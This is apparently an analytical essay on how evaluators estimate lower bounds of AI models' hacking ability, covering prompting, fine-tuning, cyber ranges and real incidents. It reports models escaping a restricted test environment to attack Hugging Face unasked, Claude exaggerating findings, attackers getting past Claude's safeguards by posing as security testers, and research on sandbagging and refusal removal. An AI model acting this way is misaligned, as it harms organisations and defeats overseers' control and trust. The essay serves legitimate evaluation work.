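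More rounds helped, with diminishing returns. Agents often repeated the same command, and long attempts could exceed the amount of text the model could handle. Rewriting the prompt worked better than starting over. After a failure, the model read the record of that attempt, along with its earlier revisions, and wrote additional guidance for the next try. This took only one extra call to the model per attempt. Because each try built on the last, the tries were not independent and the formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply, so Wei and colleagues counted whether any try had succeeded.

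The same model redesigned the workflow by proposing new sequences of planning, reasoning and tool use, and was given each sequence's score on the development tasks. Some sequences beat the original workflow on the test tasks, but the search was noisy because a single overall score gave little indication of what to fix.

The team then set a budget of 8 hours, which they priced at under $36, on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The agent's baseline success rate was 0.58 in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. Within the budget, the best method raised this rate by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to at least 0.81, equivalent to about eight more tasks out of 36.

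The baseline counts one attempt, but the methods with the largest gains allow many. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving the agent more chances, which is possible only against targets that the attacker can reset. For other targets, the attacker has to prepare by redesigning the workflow or training the model, both of which use more compute. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two situations separately.

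Wei and colleagues also regard their methods as modest. A real attacker could add a web browser, or read the failures and improve the prompt by hand, as Palisade Research did in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Developers tried fewer improvements in their own tests at the time. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task for o3, and Anthropic 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither rewrote prompts after failures or searched for better workflows. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators at least to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and to show that they have.

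### Elicitation as an experiment

An evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the model solves a particular set of tasks may have written hints that work only on those tasks. The score would then overstate the lower bound on the model's ability at similar tasks.

AISI wrote a checklist to make this search more disciplined and summarised it in July 2025. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material from leaking into development. They look for glaring failures, such as a tool the agent can't use properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report changes that made no difference, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

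AISI also wants these experiments to reflect attackers who differ in elicitation skill, security knowledge and access to computing power. This suggests reporting several lower bounds for one model. These could range from a result with a basic prompt and a small budget, which better reflects an amateur, to one with a tuned scaffold and 50 million tokens, which better reflects a well-funded group.

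*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on keeping development and testing apart. The network, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore freely on two to five tasks, tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent once, for the final score. Tests of agents are formally outside the document's scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

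This division leaves hacking benchmarks with few tasks in the final set. Cybench has 40 tasks, so its final set would contain only 8 to 12, and a single task would move the score by around 10 percentage points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. A team with few tasks could tune on one benchmark and report its results on another, although a scaffold tuned on beginners' puzzles may not suit professional ones.

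Wei and colleagues let the agent learn from its failures on a test task through prompt revision during the attack. An attacker could do the same, so the success is valid for an attacker with the same feedback, but it would be a mistake to present it as the result of a first attempt.

Readers can judge how far a floor might rise only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. Between them, AISI, McFadyen and colleagues and the International Network ask for most of the following details:

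| Condition | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on |
| Prompt and scaffold | Final versions, settings tried and discarded, and reasons for each change |
| Tools and environment | Available tools, internet access and memory system |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money |
| Attempts | Number of runs, submissions allowed in each, and feedback after each submission |
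| Scoring | Average over runs or success in any run, partial credit, and uncertainty |
| Room for improvement | Score at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the last |

A single published score doesn't show how a model's performance changes with its budget. If an evaluator reports only the result at 50 million tokens, a model that scores 20 per cent at 1, 10 and 50 million tokens looks the same as one that rises from 2 to 10 to 20 per cent over those budgets. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. It is also looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, since the hardest tasks may soon need runs that few evaluators can afford to repeat.

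## What "without task-specific fine-tuning" excludes, and what such training adds

Evaluators who report a result "without task-specific fine-tuning" may have improved the prompts, tools or budget, but they did not change the model's weights. Some had little choice, because few suitable security-tuned models were available. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of the field, the makers of such models typically don't publish them, and the published ones lack abilities such as calling tools, so the studies it covers did not use them.

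### A restriction on the evaluator

Let *E*₀ be the set of methods that leave the weights as released, and let *E*₁ be a larger set that also allows training within some budget. For any method e₀ in *E*₀:

s(m, e₀, t) ≤ C(m, E₀, t) ≤ C(m, E₁, t)

The middle term is the best result anyone can get from the model as shipped. The last term is the best result anyone can get from its weights with that training budget. A success without fine-tuning is a lower bound on both terms, but a success after training is a lower bound only on the last, because a user who can't train the model may be unable to reproduce it.

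The definition has to include the training budget, because with enough data and computing power, a team could train almost any large network to attack computers, and the result would reveal little about the original weights.

Evaluators often run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight rounded so that the model fits on a small computer. Rounding changes the weights, as fine-tuning does, but it involves no training, so it makes sense to treat it as a test setting and report it.

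The condition doesn't restrict how a model was trained before the evaluator obtained it, so the model may already have been trained on security tasks and may not be typical of general-purpose models. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) compared two models developed from the same starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with different further training. The starting model solved 19.68 per cent of NYU CTF Bench, Ornith 1.5 solved 23.40 per cent, and Nex-N2-mini solved 4.79 per cent. An evaluator could test any of the three as released, without further training, and truthfully report a floor for an off-the-shelf model of this size. That floor would be between about 5 and 23 per cent, depending on which model the evaluator chose.

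### Hard cases

You et al. call dolphin3-cyber-8b both off-the-shelf and "cyber-tuned", which can both be true if someone else did the tuning. Their experiment counts as "without task-specific fine-tuning" because they trained nothing, but its result is a lower bound only for one security variant of a small model. Ordinary models with 8 billion weights might do worse. Comparing the variant with plain Dolphin 3.0 in the same scaffold would show what the extra training contributed. The difference could be negative, as it was for Nex-N2-mini.

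The most advanced models pose the same problem on a larger scale. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks before release. (Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to success.) The name of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, suggests that it specialises in security. An outside evaluator usually can't tell how much of a developer's training involved attacking computers. The measured lower bound is still valid for the product, which is what a misuse assessment needs. But anyone claiming that hacking ability emerged from general training, without security tasks, would need the developer's training records as evidence.

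A model "with safeguards off" may have the same weights as the original, with only the filters around it switched off, or it may be a different checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) that the developer has trained not to refuse. Wallace and colleagues made a checkpoint of the second kind by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

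An evaluator who receives such a checkpoint changes no weights but tests a model that the public doesn't have, so the lower bound applies to that checkpoint. Its score may differ little from the public model's. OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7 per cent of the time in the company's hacking tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version. But if the public model refuses every task, as GPT-5.2 did in one of the settings Jones and colleagues tested, the difference could be the checkpoint's whole score.

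Putting worked examples in the prompt also doesn't change the model's weights. *Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024) contrasts this technique, called in-context learning, with fine-tuning because it needs no training but requires the user to teach the model through the prompt. A model given good examples therefore still counts as working without task-specific fine-tuning. Whether its success shows its own ability depends on what the examples contain.

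*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

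In a hacking test, general advice on how to examine a web server mainly helps the model use what it already knows, while a write-up of the target gives it new information. Notes from attacks on similar machines do some of both. With notes of any kind, the lower bound describes the model and the notes together, and it applies to attackers who have the notes or could write them. If the agent wrote the notes itself during the test, an attacker can get them by running the agent in the same way.

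Current models may not need much of this help. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* describes a February 2025 experiment in which Happe and colleagues had models attack a company-style Windows network. The models needed no reference material to do this, although their results varied from run to run.

### Scores before and after training

*Hackphyr* is an early example of what task-specific training can add. It builds on *Out of the Cage*, which introduced a simulated network called NetSecGame and used models as attackers without additional training. The best of those agents did about as well as human testers. Rigaki and colleagues wanted a model that could run locally, so they fine-tuned Zephyr-7b-β, which has 7 billion weights, on new examples of correct actions in the game. They kept the prompts and agent design from the earlier work, so differences in scaffolding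 don't explain the results.

NetSecGame is a good deal simpler than a real attack. The agent chooses among five kinds of action: scanning a network, finding services, exploiting a service, finding data and sending data out. It never has to write a working command, and in these experiments every action had a success probability of 1. (The game can include a defender, which may end the attack when it notices repeated actions.)

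The team's summary, Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025), reports that the trained model won 94 per cent of games in simpler scenarios with no defender, close to GPT-4's perfect score. It also did well in an unfamiliar scenario with three networks. The summary describes the untrained Zephyr as erratic, incoherent and prone to invalid or repetitive actions, but gives no win rate for it, so readers of the summary can't calculate the gain. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the rules of the game, since an agent that proposes invalid moves can't win however much it knows about security. The fine-tuned model still got stuck, and when it failed, it often kept searching for services instead of exploiting one.

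Li and colleagues give scores for three open models before and after training, all in the same scaffold. Their seven-person team trained each model on 164,269 recorded attempts at coding, security and hardware tasks, after checking the attempts by running them and auditing the evidence. CyberGym, the main test, has 1,507 tasks. In each, the agent must read the source code of a real program and construct an input that triggers a flaw. The CTF column pools Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and a set of web-security tasks, and its "before" figures are calculated from the gains that Li and colleagues report.

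| Starting model | CyberGym, before | CyberGym, after | CTFs, before | CTFs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% | 33.23% | 46.23% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% | 45.51% | 52.21% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% | 28.31% | 40.09% |

The models' scores before training would have been a poor guide to what they could do after it. Qwen3.8-27B solved more than five times as many CyberGym tasks as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before training, but less than 25% more afterward. With training allowed, the elicitation gap on CyberGym was at least 41.5 percentage points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and at least 8.7 for Qwen3.8-27B. Neither result could have provided a standard correction for missing training.

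Training also made the agent less likely to submit multiple candidate inputs. Before task-specific training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B submitted more than one input on 49 of 200 representative tasks and more than ten on 20. After training, those numbers fell to 7 and 2. Li and colleagues read the logs by hand and concluded that the trained model built a better-targeted input before submitting anything, so its higher score did not come from more guesses.

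These results are self-reported, and the 41.5-point gain should be interpreted cautiously. Part of the training set came from public vulnerability records, so anyone independently replicating the result would have to check how closely the set overlaps with CyberGym. The same model gained much less on NYU CTF Bench, from 21.28 to 28.19 per cent, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to CyberGym's kind of task. None of the three trained models reached the top two tiers of ExploitBench, which grades how much control an exploit achieves.

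An attacker might also gain more by switching models than by training one. Without this training, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 80.6 per cent and 82.9 per cent of CyberGym, respectively, in the same scaffold.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI explains in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that malicious users can modify the weights once they are public, so a risk assessment should cover the changes such users could feasibly make. The researchers simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

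The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, which were at high-school or college level or had no difficulty label. The model had a terminal and a web browser, and they blocked sites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional challenges for the final test.

The score on the professional challenges appeared to rise slightly, but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. The high-school and college challenges can't be used for this comparison because the model had trained on them. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so those scores couldn't be used to tell whether training had helped. All versions of gpt-oss scored at or below OpenAI's o3.

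The team also tried supervised training on successful attempts by a stronger model and had gpt-oss choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. Neither method added more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues offer several explanations for the small gain. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing contributed little, since the trained model made no attempt to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures involved general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach, and the model had already had a lot of training in those.

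In the biology experiment, by contrast, the released model scored zero on one set of free-response questions because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The untuned model's score measured the product's behaviour and was far below what someone with the weights could get.

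OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk, which OpenAI defines as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. That conclusion applies to a 2025 model and the methods OpenAI tried.

Wallace and colleagues measured a better-supported lower bound, although their study's title describes a worst-case estimate and they say they wanted to understand the ceiling for misuse. They acknowledge that their training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were basic. *Feyospace-v1* gives some idea of how much these limitations might matter. Its training set drew on 9,312 CTF environments, about 35 times as many as OpenAI's, and tens of thousands of other security environments. Its CTF scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The models,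 tests and training methods all differ, so the larger dataset may not explain the larger gain, but OpenAI's small gain is not a general limit on what fine-tuning can add.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

A model's score can rise after training because it has learned a skill, because it has begun to show one it already had, or because the scoring software can now parse its answers. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) fine-tuned seven models on about 55,000 security instructions and tested them on multiple-choice security questions. On the full set of 10,000 questions, accuracy rose by an average of 14 percentage points. But before fine-tuning, Phi 3 Mini scored only 4.8 per cent, far below what random guessing would achieve, so the software was probably failing to parse most of its answers.

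The paper reports conflicting baselines for Llama 3 8B. The untrained model scored 38.75 per cent on a set of 80 questions according to the results table, but 81.25 per cent according to the text, which also describes how better extraction of answers improved the results. The trained model scored 82.50 per cent, so training added about 44 percentage points or about one, depending on which baseline is right.

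Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't:

password + question → answer from the strong model

question alone → answer from the weak model

For instance, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to answer like Pythia-1B, a far less capable model, unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by training the model further without the password. Because they knew the ability was there, they could measure how much of it each method recovered.

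On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so this training must have revealed an ability that was already in the weights.

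Training on one category of problem also restored ability in others, even when the researchers had locked the categories with different passwords. If a model trained only on mathematics also gets better at programming, its weights probably contained the programming ability already.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. After training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden level, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Training on examples worse than a model's hidden ability may never reveal that ability in full. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which tried to elicit hacking and weapons-related abilities by training on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

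Hacking tasks offer a way round this problem, because a program can check a flag even when nobody can demonstrate the attack. One method that needs only a checker is called expert iteration. In each round, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers selected the 64 best answers, and they trained the model on those. After 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. (Wei and colleagues list a similar method, training a model on its own successful attacks, among the ways an attacker could improve an agent.)

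Reinforcement learning of this kind depends on the model occasionally succeeding by chance. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that almost never found the right answer. The 50 rounds amount to 32,000 attempts, so a model that succeeds once in a million attempts would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding even once. Training on the simulated networks where gpt-oss scored zero would face the same difficulty, and would need hints, partial credit or demonstrations to get started.

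This distinction affects how far an untuned score might be from the truth. If training reveals an ability, there may also be a prompt that brings it out, and C(m, E₀, t), the limit for the model as shipped, could be well above the measured score. In the locked models, the password is such a prompt. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that a cruder prompt, writing the first words of a locked model's answer for it, also recovers part of the hidden ability without training.

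If training creates the ability, only C(m, E₁, t) is higher. A subscriber who can't change the weights is no better off, and the untuned score may be close to the best they can get. The large gain on CyberGym could reflect a new ability or one the model already had. Li and colleagues trained on far too many examples to assume the latter. If training the same model on only a handful of them also produced a large gain, that would suggest the ability was already there.

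Failure after training is better evidence of inability than failure after prompting alone. However, results from password-locked models may overstate how well training reveals hidden abilities. These models underperform according to a simple rule, whereas a real model's underperformance could depend on context in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, models that had learned the password rule from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later.

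Researchers have since built stronger password locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* describes one that also trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to train out of it than password-locked models. Its trial used ten specially prepared models and one team of investigators, too few by the paper's own account to estimate a detection rate.

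## From practice targets to defended networks

Prompts, budgets and training all change how well a model attacks the targets an evaluator gives it, but attackers choose different ones. A floor measured on one target holds for another only under a condition. If target t′ is at least as easy as target t for model *m* under method *e*, then

s(m, e, t′) ≥ s(m, e, t)

Two copies of the same vulnerable machine meet this condition, but a practice network and a company's network almost never do. The company's network is usually harder to attack in some ways and easier in others, so anyone who applies a score from one to the other has to judge how those differences balance out.

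### How practice networks differ from real ones

The most obvious advantage an agent has in a test is that the designer has planted a weakness that leads to the goal. An agent that gets stuck can reasonably keep looking for it, whereas an attacker in a real network may be searching for a route that doesn't exist.

Most practice networks are also unmonitored. An agent can scan every machine at full speed and repeat a failed step fifty times, while a real intruder who sets off an alarm may lose all the access they have gained. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that AISI's early 2026 ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalize models for actions that would have triggered alerts. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start.

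Other features make tests harder or narrower than real attacks. The evaluator fixes both the victim and the goal, while a criminal who wants money can skip a well-maintained network and try the next one, or settle for a few files stolen along the way. The agent also has to work alone and within a budget. A person checking on it every hour could get it out of a loop like the one the small model got stuck in on Metasploitable 2.

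A simulated company also has no employees to deceive, so an agent attacking it can't use phishing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

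### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones to test whether a model could combine many skills in one attack. The 20-hour attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a corporate network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Its three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. Measured by solve rate alone, it would score zero, the same as a model that never got past the first machine, even though a real intruder might do considerable damage in 16 steps.

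Long attacks require much more reliability than single tasks. Suppose each of the 32 steps had the same chance *p* of success and one failure ended the attack. The chance of finishing would be p³², so a 30 per cent completion rate would require *p* to be about 96 per cent. Raising *p* to just over 98 per cent would double the completion rate to 60 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry them, but the calculation helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase its completion rate on a range. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, though chance could account for some of the increase.

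AISI concluded from the April result that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. These qualifications closely match the test conditions. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

On Cooling Tower, an industrial range, Mythos Preview first stalled in the office network and later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did not treat the first failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

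Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy, tested two unnamed models on physical industrial equipment, including programmable controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the models met the objectives in all eight scenarios. In one, they went from breaching the perimeter to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. Operators gave them the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical manuals.

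The experiment supports a lower bound for models working under supervision, because a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. Firewalls, network separation and endpoint protection (software that guards individual computers) delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, and in one test a local-control setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely. In other cases, the models looked for another method or way in.

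### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise.

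Its accounts and permissions run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing them across an organisation. AISI set up three separate installations, for corporate use, management, and research and development. Help Net Security lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. The agents began on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this objective.

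| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving that run out is therefore reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still give 11 successes in 12 runs.

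Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain these results. The network was new and AISI gave the agents no internet access, so they had no write-up to recall or look up. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

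GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish an upper limit even for that model. According to Infobae, AISI thinks it might succeed with more time, more compute or a different set-up. AISI's own forecast is another reason to be cautious about claims that a target is too hard. Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor solved it the first time AISI used the target.

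A range that models always solve is also less useful for comparing them. Solve rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, so only time and cost show that the newer one did better. AISI worries that at this pace models could become too capable for new ranges before it finishes building them.

### Testing the Zero Energy result against its caveats

The models were run without safeguards, so the lower bound applies only to people who can use them that way. The other caveats concern the network and affect which targets the lower bound covers.

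The most serious problem is a router configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, when they should first have had to break into computers at the edge of the network. The models still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise", in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

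Penetration testers often start from such a position, and many real attackers reach it through phishing or stolen accounts. The result is therefore a lower bound on the models' ability when they already have internal access, and it doesn't show whether they could have gained that access themselves. If GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same misconfigured network and still failed, the error alone wasn't enough to solve the range. Mathur reports that the next version will test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much difficulty gaining initial access adds.

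The error also weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's design review found no complete route to the goal. It adds that AISI's own review missed the router error. The reviewers had approved a design, but the models attacked the network as built, which was weaker. (A network with a mistake that its owners haven't noticed is, of course, fairly realistic.)

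The network also lacked some standard protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows features, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because they did not work well in its simulated machines. The network's software updates dated from before September 2026. Diario TI puts the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra at 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks out of date.

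How much these gaps matter depends on whether the successful attacks used them. If an attack would have worked with Credential Guard on and every update installed, the lower bound also applies to networks with those protections. The logs of the 23 successful runs may include such attacks, but only a rerun with the protections in place would show whether they still work.

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. Such a team would have most of a day to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's attack, which took a median of 15.4 hours, and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects attacks like these to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. AISI also didn't ask the agents to be stealthy, so any conspicuous activity doesn't show that they couldn't have been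 stealthier.

One way to see what remains unmeasured is to split an attack into three parts:

P(success) = a × s × u

Here *a* is the chance of getting into the network, *s* is the chance of reaching the goal from there if nobody intervenes, and *u* is the chance that defenders fail to stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. Zero Energy measured *s* on one network, where twelve successes in twelve attempts support a floor of 78 per cent. With invented values of 50 per cent for *a* and 25 per cent for *u*, the floor for the whole attack would be about 10 per cent. A good enough security team could bring *u*, and therefore the whole product, close to zero.

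The network's size and layout could have made the attack easier or harder. It was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It had no real users to trick, but it also had none of the forgotten old systems that make many companies easier to attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live networks. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. That seems reasonable to me, but it depends on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many networks are run, which testing on the range could not show.

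### Unplanted flaws in real software

Testers can avoid some of these problems by attacking real products. Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using the FrontierCyber suite. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has a security objective that can be checked, but no planted flaw. Some require the model to find a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

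| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the Elite tier. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so Irregular's difficulty labels evidently don't predict what these models find difficult. The models' failure to solve any Elite challenges may reflect a real barrier, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of Elite challenges and attempts, which Irregular doesn't give.

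In one of the solved challenges, GPT-6 Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that could run commands on the server. The exploit worked on several release lines, including the latest. This is about as close as a test can come to a real target, because real servers running the same software have the same flaw. The result applies to those servers if an attacker can reach them, and it doesn't depend on how well a simulation resembles them.

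In a second case, the model found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, and used it to take control of the affected process. Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally confines such code. A complete attack on an ordinary user would need another exploit to escape the sandbox, so the result sets a lower bound only for the first part of the attack.

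The model found a way to let an app with permission to read text messages also alter or delete them on a modern, fully updated mobile device. An attacker would first have to get such an app onto the victim's phone.

A second suite, CyScenarioBench, tests long operations that require planning and recovery from failure. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and averaged 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

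Irregular also ran a set of 22 short tasks that bear on what Zero Energy left out. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 per cent respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. These results suggest that the newer model was better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection. However, the set is small, and scores on short evasion tasks may be poor predictors of whether a model could hide from a security team for 15 hours.

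OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model qualifies if it can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

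Irregular's real-software challenges are closer to the first condition, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition. AISI's result supports the rating if a network with a misconfigured router and no Credential Guard still counts as hardened.

### Break-ins outside the laboratory

When a model helps break into a real organisation, the target is realistic by definition. One confirmed case proves that such a break-in is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate, because failed attempts usually go unrecorded and the public hears only about attacks that someone detected and chose to disclose.

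*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few key decisions in each campaign.

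The case shows that outsiders could use a commercial product in successful attacks on real organisations, which a test without safeguards can't show. But the lower bound it sets is for a skilled group and its model together, since people chose the victims, built the framework around Claude and decided when to proceed. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its contribution to success. Measuring that contribution would require knowing how many of the organisations the group could have entered without Claude, and a state-sponsored group could probably have entered some.

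Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could observe only its own service, so the case can't be used to estimate how many similar campaigns used other models or escaped notice.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had almost the opposite features. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had directed them to attack the company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists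 this among several incidents in which models had been asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

This is strong evidence that models can attack a real company without a person choosing the victim or guiding the steps, but much weaker evidence about any one model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A single agent, or 700 agents running only GPT-5.6 Sol, might have failed. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved, so the incident adds nothing to the Zero Energy evidence about that model.

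GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, yet it took part in a successful attack on a real company in July. Its failures on the range therefore did not mean that real companies were safe from it, at least when it was working with a stronger model and hundreds of other agents.

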